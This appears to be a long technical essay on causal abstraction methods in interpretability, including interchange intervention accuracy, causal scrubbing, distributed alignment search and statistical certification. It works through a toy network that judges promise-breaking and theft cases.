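One agreement is weak evidence, but the weights let us check every case. The second hidden layer uses only the sum of the two units in each group, n for needs and t for treatment. The output is |n − t| − 0.99(n + t), or 0 if that is negative. Each sum is 0 for a match and 1 for a difference, so there are four combinations. The output is 0 when n and t are equal and 0.01 when they differ, as the rule requires, whether the values came from the inputs or from an intervention.

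The check covers only states that some input produces. No input puts (1, 1) into the first group, because Ann's need minus Ben's and Ben's minus Ann's can't both be positive. If a researcher forces (1, 1) there in the same case, n is 2 and the network outputs "fair", whereas someone who read two equal units as "the needs match" would have predicted "unfair". The function for that group therefore has to leave (1, 1) undefined.

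The number of cases in an exhaustive check grows quickly. *Causal Abstraction* works through a similar network that compares shapes instead of needs. Each of its four places can hold one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. Replacing both intermediate values with values from other inputs gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. Geiger and colleagues verified the match with code.

### Why trained networks need a translation

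Someone built that circuit so that each comparison had its own units. Nothing in training favors this arrangement. Researchers have known since the 1980s that trained networks tend to use overlapping codes, in which one unit helps represent several things and each thing involves many units.

An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows how such a code defeats a search unit by unit. A network computes whether two facts both hold, but stores them on axes tilted by 20 degrees. For the promise principle, let the facts be P, the agent breaks a promise, and N, there is no grave excuse, so that the result is D. The two hidden units hold, to two decimal places,

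- y1 = 0.94P + 0.34N
- y2 = −0.34P + 0.94N.

The next step computes 1.28y1 + 0.60y2, which equals P + N, and sets D to 1 if the total is 2.

When an agent keeps a harmless promise, the units hold (0.34, 0.94) and D is 0. A researcher wants to change P to 1 without changing N, which should make D equal 1. When an agent breaks a promise without an excuse, the units hold (1.28, 0.60). Copying only the first of these numbers into the original case gives (1.28, 0.94) and a total of about 2.2, so D stays at 0. Copying only the second gives a total of about 0.8, which also fails. Copying both numbers also copies the other case's value of N, which does no harm here but would if the other agent had an excuse.

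The direction (0.94, −0.34) solves the problem. The original state has a value of 0 along it, and the breach has a value of 1. Raising the value from 0 to 1 moves the state to (1.28, 0.60), so the total is 2 and D becomes 1. In every case, a change along this direction alters P but not N.

A translation generalizes this kind of redescription. It is an invertible map τ from the values of the old variables to the values of new ones, so it loses no information. If F stands for all the old functions together, the new functions are F*(v) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v))). They convert the new values back to old ones, apply the old functions, and convert the result to new values. An alignment map is a translation that re-describes a hidden state so that a high-level variable corresponds to particular new coordinates.

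A network can easily use a rotated code, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums and its weights can undo the rotation. That is presumably why rotation was enough for the trained network that judged whether two pairs of objects are alike. Rotation may not always be enough. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude, which no rotation can separate. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear code.

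### Implementation, relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation combines the two operations, first re-describing the network's state and then grouping the new variables. For a class C of allowed translations, such as all rotations, the high-level model ℋ is an abstraction-under-translation of ℒ, relative to C, if some τ in C makes ℋ a constructive abstraction of τ(ℒ). The network implements the rule, relative to C, exactly when this holds.

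Whether the lookup network counts as implementing the rule depends on the phrase "relative to C". The network has two internal values, "the needs match" and the verdict, and it outputs the verdict. We can define a new variable that is true when these two values agree. In every ordinary run, this variable is true exactly when the treatment matches. Replacing the verdict with it loses no information, because the verdict can be recovered from "the needs match" and the new variable. Described in these variables, the lookup network implements the comparing rule.

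To set "the needs match" to false in the new description of the lookup network, the researcher has to fix the old value at false and also replace the function that produces the verdict with one that returns "fair" when the treatment differs. Ordinarily, changing the old value doesn't affect the verdict, as the experiment on Ann and Ben showed. The verdict now changes because the researcher has replaced that function.

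If C contains only linear maps, it excludes this translation, because whether two values agree is not a weighted sum of them. If C contains every invertible map, the lookup network implements the comparing rule, and under mild conditions so does every network that gives the right verdicts. A claim that a network implements a principle is therefore incomplete unless it specifies C.

### From yes or no to a degree

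Trained networks almost never satisfy the equation on every intervention, so approximate abstraction measures how nearly they do. In *Causal Abstraction*, the researcher chooses a measure of how close two high-level states are, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic, such as the mean, that turns all the comparisons into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is the mean when each comparison is scored 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measured the worst case by taking the largest distance instead of the mean.

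The choice of statistic can greatly affect how accurate a description appears. One example in *Causal Abstraction* compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two are equal for 55 of the 100 pairs of digits and differ by 10 for the other 45, where the addition carries. The average gap is 4.5, which wrongly suggests that a description ignoring carrying is always somewhat off.

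A network's agreement with a moral principle could be similarly patchy. If a network departed from the promise principle only when an agent broke a promise to avoid grave harm, and such cases made up 2 per cent of the interventions, mean agreement would be 98 per cent but worst-case agreement would be zero. Someone relying on the network to recognise excuses would care much more about the worst case.

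Strictly speaking, a network that follows the comparing rule on all inputs but one implements a slightly different rule, which has an exception for that input. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule may still be the better explanation, perhaps because it predicts more, or because some larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. But we can call the odd answer an error in applying the principle only if we have already ranked the simpler, less accurate rule above the exact one, and the score doesn't determine that ranking.

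### Is an abstraction only a summary?

The weights determine everything the thirteen-number network will do. "The needs match" is shorthand for two units holding (0, 0), and the comparing rule is shorthand for what later layers do with them. A sceptic can therefore object that an abstraction only summarises many low-level facts. On this view, the units produce the verdict, and the principle is a convenient way to talk about the units. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues accept the sceptic's premise that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network.

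Their reply relies on interventionism, an approach to causal explanation that they take largely from the philosopher James Woodward. On this approach, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, and so being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can't answer such a question about an intermediate variable from a table of sixteen verdicts, but we can from the comparing rule. The rule implies that flipping "the needs match" flips the verdict, which is true of the network in the worked example and false of the lookup network under ordinary interventions. Both networks give the same sixteen verdicts, so the abstraction does more than summarize them.

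LIME, a widely used method, only summarises a network's verdicts. It fits a simple, readable model to the network's answers on inputs close to a chosen one, and gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour. Its developers present this as an advantage, but it makes LIME unsuitable for testing whether a network implements the rule, because LIME would explain the comparing network and the lookup network identically.

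An abstraction does seem to summarise interventions as well as verdicts, but this is a much weaker objection for the sceptic to make. Total cholesterol was also a summary, and it failed because its parts had different effects. When a summary passes, the differences between its parts don't matter. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, because scarlet would have done as well. In the fairness network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first group have the same effect on the verdict. "The needs differ" describes what they share, and reporting the exact numbers would add a detail that makes no difference to the verdict.

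The reply leaves the choice of C open. Interventionists value control, and rewiring the lookup network gives perfect control, because every intervention on the comparing rule has a counterpart with the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues say that on a minimal interventionist view this looks "impeccable". They accept it as implementation in a minimal sense but deny that every such implementation explains much. Excluding it requires a further standard, such as a notion of which variables are natural or an independent theory of what a state represents. The minimal sense is too weak for testing whether a principle drives the verdicts, because in the rewired network the researcher made the verdict depend on "the needs match".

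The reply also doesn't guarantee anything about new cases. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two results agree. If she uses the general rule, she should do just as well when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the internal state that seemed to mean "same" meant only "same expression". Similarly, a network might use one group of units to compare Ann's and Ben's needs in stories about food, but handle medical need in some other way. An exact abstraction on the food stories would be correct, but it wouldn't show how the network handles medical need.

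Geiger and colleagues think abstraction is most useful when it helps with this kind of prediction, and that it will help only if the network itself uses the variables. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues that offers some support. The study used only linear translations and found that locating a task's causal variables inside a language model helped predict how the model would do on altered versions of the task. One such task was judging whether a price lies between two numbers, which was altered by changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The result is encouraging for linear maps, but arithmetic on prices is a much more clearly defined task than judging excuses.

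### Causal scrubbing and other standards

Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers don't agree on which notion of abstraction suits which purpose. They propose a stricter form of constructive abstraction. The usual form compares the results of interventions on whole models, and theirs also requires each function in the high-level model to correspond to its own part of the low-level model. To implement the promise principle under this definition, a network would need one identifiable part that computes D from P and H, and another that computes W from D and T.

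Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also copies internal values between cases, but unlike causal abstraction, it makes only replacements that should leave the verdict unchanged if the hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is that a certain site carries D, the researcher replaces that site's state with its state from a random case that has the same value of D. Connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get values from cases chosen entirely at random. The procedure works backwards from the output through every connection in the network, drawing new cases as it goes, and the score is the share of the original performance that remains.

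This procedure uses the high-level model only to determine which cases count as alike. As *Causal Abstraction* notes, nobody intervenes on that model, so its predictions about changed values go untested. A high-level model could work out both matches for Ann and Ben correctly and still get every verdict backwards, answering "unfair" when the two results agree. It would sort the cases into the same groups as the correct rule and so lead to the same replacements and the same score, although constructive abstraction would reject it on the first input.

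Causal scrubbing also accepts claims that attribute more information to a site than it holds. Suppose a site holds only the final verdict W, but a researcher claims that it holds all three facts P, H and T. Scrubbing replaces the site's state only with states from cases where all three facts are the same. Those cases have the same verdict, so the site's state doesn't change and the claim passes. Constructive abstraction rejects the claim because the site has only two possible states, which can't represent eight different combinations of facts.

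In other respects scrubbing is the stricter test. An ordinary interchange intervention changes the chosen site and leaves the rest of the network processing the base case. Scrubbing replaces everything, and where one unit feeds several later ones, it can give each of them a value from a different case. A network may need those values to come from the same case, for instance because it checks one against another. A hypothesis that omits this check can pass every single-site swap and still lose much of its score when scrubbing mixes cases.

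## Running the swaps and scoring them

To test the promise principle, a researcher copies the network's value for D, the undefeated breach, from one case into another. By this point the researcher has picked a site that should carry D. One swap then takes four steps:

1. Run the source case through the network and store the state at the site.
2. Run the base case, write the stored state in at the site, let the later layers finish, and record the verdict.
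3. Make the same swap in the causal model: compute D for the source, put it in place of the base's own D, and compute W.
4. Score 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they don't.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the average score over many pairs of base b and source s:

IIA = average of 1[ℒ_site←s(b) = ℋ_D←s(b)]

The bracket equals 1 when the network ℒ and the high-level model ℋ give the same verdict after the swap. Since W = D or T, ℋ always predicts the verdict "D of the source or T of the base".

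For example, suppose the agent in the base story breaks a promise with no grave excuse, and the agent in the source story breaks a promise to avoid grave harm but also steals. Under the principle, both agents act wrongly. D is 0 in the source because the excuse defeats the breach, and T is 0 in the base. Swapping the source's value of D into the base therefore gives a predicted verdict of "permissible", which neither story gets by itself.

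The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with addition. A network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before the third. The base 1, 3, 5 gives 9 and the source 4, 5, 6 gives 15. Copying the source's partial sum (4 + 5 = 9) into the base should give 9 + 5 = 14. A network is unlikely to output 14 by accident, but a model choosing between two moral verdicts can easily match the predicted one by accident, so the choice of pairs matters much more in a moral test.

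Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, notes that many researchers know this operation as activation patching. He distinguishes it from steering a network or adding noise to its states, because the values written in are ones the network produces for some input. The researcher also doesn't need to know which numbers mean "D is 1", because the state the site holds on a source input counts as that input's value of D.

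### Sixty-four pairs and four networks

The eight kinds of case make 64 ordered pairs, including eight that pair a case with itself. Suppose four networks give the principle's verdict on every case and differ only in what the tested site carries. An idle site carries nothing that later layers use.

| What the site carries | After the swap, the verdict is "wrong" if | All 64 pairs | The 12 where the verdict should change | The 52 where it should stay |
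|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | D is 1 in the source, or T is 1 in the base | 64 (100%) | 12 | 52 |
| Nothing (idle) | D or T is 1 in the base | 52 (81%) | 0 | 52 |
| Only P | P is 1 in the source and H is 0 in the base, or T is 1 in the base | 56 (88%) | 6 | 50 |
| The finished verdict | W is 1 in the source | 40 (63%) | 9 | 31 |

Half the bases include a theft, and for those the prediction is "wrong" whatever the source. For the other four bases, the prediction equals the source's D. Three of them have D = 0, and each is paired with two sources that have D = 1. The remaining one has D = 1 and is paired with six sources that have D = 0. The verdict should therefore change in 3 × 2 + 6 = 12 pairs, and swapping at a site that has no effect on the verdict will still match the prediction in the other 52.

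So a site that plays no part in the verdict can have an IIA of 81 per cent, and can even score higher than a site that completely determines the verdict. The finished-verdict site fails on 24 pairs. In half of them, a theft in the source makes a theft-free base "wrong". In the other half, a source with a permissible act removes the effect of the base's theft on the verdict.

On the 12 pairs where the verdict should change, the idle site drops to zero and the finished verdict rises from last place to first with 75 per cent, because it usually does change when it should. Running only those pairs would be misleading in a different way. If writing any foreign state into a site disrupted the computation enough to flip the verdict, that site would score 12 out of 12 on them, but it would fail on the other 52, where the verdict should stay the same.

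Only one of the 64 pairs, the one worked through above, rules out all three rivals in the table. Swapping at the idle site, the P site or the finished-verdict site leaves that pair's verdict at "wrong". But a site that carried only H would still pass, since writing "grave harm" into an unexcused breach also makes it permissible. The researcher therefore needs several kinds of pair and should report a score for each.

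Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the only part of the high-level model IIA uses is its output after the swap. Any other causal model that predicts "D of the source, or T of the base" would get the same score. The claim that D comes from P and H affects the test only by determining which sources have D equal to 1.

### Which pairs to run

A site's average score depends on which pairs are tested. In the 64 pairs, half the bases include a theft. If nine in ten of them did, and the other facts stayed evenly mixed, the idle site would score 96 per cent. If no case included a theft, only 16 pairs would remain. The idle site would get 10 of them right and the P site 12, but the finished-verdict site would get all 16, the same as a site that carries D.

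Tests of written explanations have had the same problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checks whether a network's explanation mentions a change that altered its answer. The overall score drops only when the answer flips and the explanation omits the change. If five answers in a hundred flip and no explanation mentions the change, the score is still 95 per cent. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the change when the answer flips.

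For the promise principle, the simplest remedy is to fix in advance how many pairs go into each of the 64 cells and to write several stories for each kind of case. A weighted average can then reflect whatever mix of cases people care about without hiding the results from the cells that test the principle.

Some swaps also require the two stories to have matching wording. A researcher can swap the state at the last word of the prompt between any two stories, but the state at the word "promised" has no counterpart in a story that describes the promise differently. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which traces how networks judge whether text and images are safe, swaps states word by word only when two texts have equal length and differ at exactly one token (a word or piece of a word). Such pairs make a clean comparison, but few pairs of moral stories differ by only one token,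 and those that do may not represent the rest.

### The chosen word or the shift behind it

IIA depends only on the network's final verdict, not on how close the network was to giving the other one. The log odds measure that closeness. They are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "wrong" to the probability of "permissible", so they are positive when "wrong" is more likely. Suppose one swap moves the log odds from 6 to 0.5, and another moves them from 0.2 to −0.1. Only the second swap changes the verdict, so IIA counts only that one as a success, although the first is much better evidence that the site matters.

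Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure how far a swap shifts the model toward the source's answer. They take the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and divide the change after a swap by the change after replacing the whole input with the source story. An effect of 1 means the two changes are equal.

Their measure registers differences that IIA can't. On pairs where copying the whole state already changes the answer, a learned site that pushes the log odds much further than the full copy does still scores only 1 on IIA. A bigger push isn't necessarily better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a learned direction for sentiment that scored 109.8 per cent at its best layer, where copying the whole state scored exactly 100. They attribute most such excesses to the objective used to train the direction.

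Dividing by the whole-input effect only works when the swap should produce the source's answer. In the pair above, the base and the source are both "wrong", so replacing the whole input hardly changes the log odds of "wrong" over "permissible", while the swap should change them a lot. For pairs like this, the researcher can report the raw shift in the predicted direction and compare it with the usual gap in log odds between clearly wrong and clearly permissible cases.

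Sometimes a swap leads to neither verdict. Muratore and Mathis separate two quantities: how much of the network's probability falls on the listed answers, and how that share divides among them. Suppose a swap leaves 0.30 on "wrong", 0.10 on "permissible" and 0.60 on other words. Between the two listed answers, "wrong" is favored three to one. But most of the probability is on other words, so the swap likely damaged the computation.

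In real networks, an intervention can change the answer without producing the predicted one. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies networks that pick the larger of two numbers, and sorts the answers after each intervention into categories, including one for "other". In one example, the two runs used the pairs (99, 61) and (12, 61), so the answer should have been 99 or 61, but the network answered 12. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) swapped states between 16 pairs of problems in a multimodal language model, at eight layers and three places in the input. Thirteen of the freely written answers changed, and the original correct answers became less likely on average, but no swap produced the predicted answer. Counting the changed answers as successes would have wrongly suggested some evidence for the hypothesis.

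### Cases the network already gets wrong

Suppose the network calls an excused breach "wrong" before any intervention. This case may fail the comparison when used as a base, regardless of what the site encodes, and when used as a source it may supply a value of D that differs from the label.

Many researchers drop such cases. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* runs interventions only on pairs that the network tells apart correctly, chosen separately for each network. Its broader analyses of what the hidden states contain keep all 57 text pairs and all 60 image pairs, including the misclassified ones. Dropping errors is reasonable for studying how the network reaches the principle's verdict when it does reach it, but not for testing whether the principle governs the network's verdicts in general, because the discarded cases are evidence against that.

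Muratore and Mathis instead take the expected answers from the network itself. On natural science questions, a part of the state that they trained on the network's own answers followed those answers, including the wrong ones, better than a part trained on the correct answers.

The promise test could use the same idea. If the network outputs "wrong" for a theft-free breach, the researcher sets D to 1 for that story, whatever the labellers thought of the excuse. A high score would then show that one internal value tracks which breaches the network classifies as wrong, but not that grave harm is the network's criterion. The researcher should therefore report this score beside the score from the original labels, along with the number of cases each analysis leaves out.

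### Baselines

One of the two baselines in the table, running the base input without a swap, scores 52 out of 64. A site's score is informative only if it is higher than that.

Copying the source's states at every position of a layer scores 40. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when base and source have the same length and their words line up, this has exactly the same effect as switching to the source input. The network then gives the source's verdict, so the table's row for the finished verdict also applies to this baseline. The baseline needs no training and no hypothesis about D, yet it gets 9 of the 12 changing pairs right.

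Copying the whole state at a single position is more common. Muratore and Mathis call this full-vector baseline crude because one state carries many variables at once. It is a useful comparison for the same reason. If a narrow site for D does no better than the full state around it, the researcher has no evidence that the site isolates D from P, H or the verdict.

A self-swap checks the software by copying a state from the base into the same place in the base, which should change nothing. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, the self-swap preserved the network's ordinary answer in all 128 trials. Only 112 of those answers were correct, so a researcher who looked only at correct answers might have blamed the swap for 16 errors the network made without it.

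### How many swaps are enough

In the toy example, 64 swaps are the whole population. Real stories vary within each kind, so a test samples them and its score has a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If n independent swaps each score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. Sixty-four swaps then have a margin of 17 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the P site's 88 per cent from the idle site's 81. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,600 swaps.

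The pairs also have to be independent, and a hundred pairs made from ten stories are not. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* reports 384 results from repeated interventions on 16 pairs, and says they should not count as 384 separate problems.

A margin of error calculated for a fixed number of swaps doesn't account for what happens when researchers watch results come in, stop when the score looks good enough, or go looking for failures. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers first declare which inputs and interventions the score is about, so that IIA becomes an average over a stated population. They then report a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals computed as the experiment runs, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true average. This guarantee remains valid if they stop early.

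The simplest confidence sequence divides the permitted error δ among the swaps, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth. This widens the margin from 17 points to 31 after 64 swaps, and from 4.3 to 9.5 after 1,000.

Asiaee's more efficient version uses bets. For each candidate disagreement rate m, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that m is wrong. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher therefore rejects every m for which the capital reaches 20. If the gambler bets half the capital against a disagreement rate of 10 per cent, each agreement between the network and the causal model multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. If they agree on all of the first 62 swaps, the capital passes 20, and the researcher can conclude that IIA is above 90 per cent.

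Asiaee tried the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each explanation under test was a smaller network that kept some of the 512 units in one hidden layer, and the interventions swapped each kept unit between two images with a set probability. When that probability was 0.1, the smaller network with the 256 most variable units agreed with the original on 99 per cent of swaps. Betting certified at least 90 per cent agreement after 64 swaps, and the Hoeffding sequence took 1,141. Certification takes more swaps when the score is close to the threshold. Another smaller network, with 93 per cent agreement, needed 1,813 swaps with betting, and the Hoeffding sequence had not certified it after 10,000.

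When Asiaee raised the swap probability to 0.5, agreement for the 256-unit version fell from 99 to 69 per cent, although neither network had changed. A reader who sees only an IIA of 99 per cent can't tell that stronger swaps would have lowered it so much.

The proposal also lets researchers sample suspected failures more heavily without distorting the overall score. Suppose again that a network fails on excused breaches and nothing else, and that these make up 2 per cent of the sources. A researcher who suspects this might draw half the sources from the usual mix and half from excused breaches. Excused breaches would then make up 51 per cent of the sample, and a plain average would give a failure rate of 51 per cent. Asiaee's method weights each result by how common its intervention is in the declared population relative to the sample. Each excused breach therefore gets a weight of 0.02/0.51,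 which brings the estimate back to 2 per cent.

In the digit experiments, adaptive sampling, which learned from earlier failures, did not save much time over ordinary random sampling. Where true agreement was about 55 per cent, random sampling needed a median of 88 swaps to establish that agreement was below 70 per cent, and adaptive sampling needed 118. Where true agreement was about 92 per cent, certifying that it was at least 90 per cent took a median of 1,217 swaps with random sampling and 3,800 with adaptive sampling. These figures are rough because each setting had only five runs, but they give little reason to expect a speed-up. The better reason to oversample excuses is to see enough of them to learn how they fail.

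When many sites are searched, the best of several hundred scores will look good partly by luck, so a further correction is needed. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of sites. For 320 sites and 1,000 swaps at each, this raises the fixed-sample Hoeffding margin from 4.3 points to 6.9. The researcher can instead choose the site using one set of stories and score it on another.

None of this establishes what a score means. Asiaee separates estimating a quantity reliably from showing that the explanation captures the causal structure, and claims only to help with estimation. With enough swaps, a researcher could establish that a site's IIA is very close to 81 per cent even though the site is idle.

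### The 2021 experiments on language inference

Geiger and three colleagues had already made many of these choices in 2021, when they tested networks on natural language inference. In this task, a network is given two sentences and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. The sentences came from templates. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An invisible filler symbol replaced missing words so that every pair lined up position by position.

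The high-level model was a tree that works out how matching phrases relate and combines the results. The researchers tested 13 simplified versions of it, each with one intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two noun phrases in object position. In one example, the base pairs "some happy baker" with "no baker". These contradict each other, and "happy baker" is narrower than "baker". The source pairs "happy person" with "happy baker", so the first phrase is broader. Writing that relation into the base should change "contradiction" to "neutral", because there can be some happy person and no baker.

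They compared BERT, a pretrained language network, with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that started from random weights. BERT got 88.5 per cent of the hard test items right, and the BiLSTM got 46.3 per cent. They tested each variable at different locations in the network, sometimes dozens. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs.

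Their score was stricter than IIA. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, matched the high-level model, and required at least one of those swaps to change the predicted label. On the promise principle, this measure would give the site for D all eight cases, the P site five, the finished verdict four and the idle site none. The finished verdict's four cases are the ones without theft. The measure is useful because it identifies the cases on which a hypothesis holds exactly.

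BERT's best result was 383 examples out of 1,000, for the relation between the object noun phrases. The site was in the fourth layer, above the object's adjective in the first sentence. The other 12 variables got between 5.5 and 21.4 per cent. No variable got more than 2.5 per cent in the BiLSTM. Probes found information about the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location the researchers examined in BERT, but the swaps worked at only a few.

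The researchers also tested similar alternatives, which added a word to the four that determine the noun-phrase relation or left out one or two. All of them scored lower, but the one that added the subject noun of the first sentence still scored 37.2 per cent, only 11 examples behind the noun-phrase relation. That lead is small, given that the score was the best from many locations. The experiment is good evidence that BERT used something like the noun-phrase relation on part of the task, but much weaker evidence about exactly which words went into it.

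## Finding the part of the network that carries a variable of the principle

A network's units and directions aren't labelled with the variables they carry, so researchers have to search for them. In the 2021 experiments on BERT, finding the best site for a variable sometimes meant trying dozens of locations. A newer language model has many more places to look for D, the undefeated breach. A network with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which is small by current standards, computes 4,800 hidden states while it processes a story of 150 tokens. If a single unit carried D, there would be nearly 20 million candidates, but D may instead lie along a direction that involves all 4,096 units of a state.

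The usual strategy is to write the high-level model first, then search the network for states that behave like its variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this "what-then-where". Early searches tested one group of units at a time, which is slow and misses any variable that the network stores along a direction not aligned with individual units.

### Distributed alignment search

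Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced much of this search with training. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), takes one hidden state, such as the state in layer 15 at the last token, and learns which directions in it behave like a chosen variable:

1. The researcher chooses the layer, the position and a number k of directions.
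2. The software starts from a random rotation matrix, which re-describes the hidden state along new directions at right angles to one another. The first k directions are the candidate site.
3. It takes a base and a source, copies the source's values along those k directions into the base's state, rotates the state back and lets the later layers finish.
4. It compares the network's verdict with the verdict of the high-level model after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation slightly to make that verdict more probable.

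The software repeats the last two steps over many pairs. If R is the matrix whose k columns are the chosen directions, the swap is

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

Here Rᵀh gives the k values of a hidden state h along the site. The bracket is the difference between the two stories' values, and R turns that difference into a change in the full hidden state. Everything at right angles to the site keeps its base value.

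Training reduces a loss, which for each pair is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the predicted verdict after the swap. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each entry of the matrix would affect the average loss, then moves all the entries in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent can't use IIA directly, because a tiny rotation usually changes no verdicts and so leaves IIA unchanged.

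Training changes only the rotation, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen. Otherwise, training could build the principle into the network, and a high score would not be evidence about the original network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-unit network like the tilted one that combined P, a broken promise, with N, the absence of a grave excuse. This time the units hold

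- h1 = 0.94P − 0.34N
- h2 = 0.34P + 0.94N,

and the network sets D to 1 if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Suppose the researcher wants a site for P and sets k to 1, so that the only thing to learn is the angle between the direction and the first unit's axis. There are two training pairs. In one, the base agent keeps a harmless promise and the source agent breaks one without an excuse, so copying P should change D to 1. In the other, the base agent breaks a promise without an excuse and the source agent breaks one with an excuse. P is 1 in both stories, so D should stay at 1. The table shows h1 + h2 after each swap.

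| Direction | Pair where D should become 1 | Pair where D should stay 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (first unit alone) | 1.54, fails | 2.22, passes |
| 20° | 1.88, passes | 1.88, passes |
| 40° | 1.92, passes | 1.40, fails |
| 90° (second unit alone) | 0.94, fails | 0.94, fails |

At 40°, the direction picks up some of N along with P, so some of the source's excuse enters the base and cancels the breach. Turning the direction back by one degree raises both totals, the second by about 0.02, so gradient descent turns it towards 20°, the angle at which the network stores P.

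Without the pair where nothing should change, training would have settled near 32°, where the total is highest. That direction gets the omitted pair wrong.

### What DAS found in trained networks

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the version of the Ann-and-Ben task that compares two pairs of objects. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units and made no errors. With 8 directions for each comparison in the first layer, the network's output matched the comparing rule's after every swap. One direction for each comparison gave an IIA of 88 per cent, and two gave 97 per cent. The best score was 57 per cent in the second layer and 50 per cent, which is chance, in the third. A brute-force search through blocks of neighbouring units in the first layer reached only 60 per cent.

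They also trained sites for two other high-level models that solve the task perfectly. A model that represents only the first comparison reached 90 per cent in the same network, as expected if the network makes both comparisons. A model that represents only the identity of the first object reached at most 55 per cent, even in a larger network. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the training pairs and the best of three runs.

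A site can pass the interchange test for a variable without storing that variable as a single value. To check for this, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the site for the first comparison, to find the identity of the first object. It scored 51 per cent, so the site seems to hold the comparison itself. The same check gave a different result in a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence entails another. Swaps at a site for "this word entails that word" agreed with the high-level model every time, but a second rotation inside the site found the identities of the words with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The site stored the two words separately, and later layers computed the relation between them.

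This matters for D because a site that stores P and H side by side, without combining them, would still pass every swap test for D. Copying both facts also copies whatever follows from them. After finding a site for D, a researcher should therefore search inside it for a part that carries P alone. If swapping that part changes the verdict as swapping P should, the network hasn't yet combined the breach with the excuse at that site.

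The first application to a general-purpose language model came from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a network with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Four causal models solve the task perfectly, and the researchers trained a site for each:

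| Intermediate variable | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | about 50% | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 50% | 86% |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 60% | 70% |
| The two limits as a single item | about 60% | 72% |

The two boundary-check accounts score 35 to 40 points higher than a random rotation, and the other two accounts score 10 to 12 points higher. This is good evidence that Alpaca compared the price with the limits. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, IIA for the two boundary checks still reached 71 per cent, so the network may have made the comparisons on those prompts too and gone wrong at a later step.

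Wu and colleagues also developed Boundless DAS, in which k is learned during training along with the rotation, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. Each variable is assigned a range of the rotated directions with soft boundaries, which move and sharpen during training. At the successful sites, the final ranges covered 5 to 10 per cent of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 directions.

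### Automating the rest of the search

Boundless DAS still needs someone to choose the layers and positions. *HyperDAS* (2025) automates the choice of positions with a second network, which picks the tokens where a concept appears and constructs the directions for it. With Llama3-8B, it achieved the best results at the time on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its continent or language. Its developers designed it with the risk in mind that such a powerful method could put new information into the network instead of finding what was there.

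Muratore and Mathis drop a different requirement of ordinary DAS, that every training pair have a predicted answer from the high-level model. Their method pairs prompts at random and needs only the list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. The rule can include a condition under which nothing should change. This suits D, since the verdict should stay the same whenever the base includes a theft. The method performed on par with supervised alignment on a shared benchmark.

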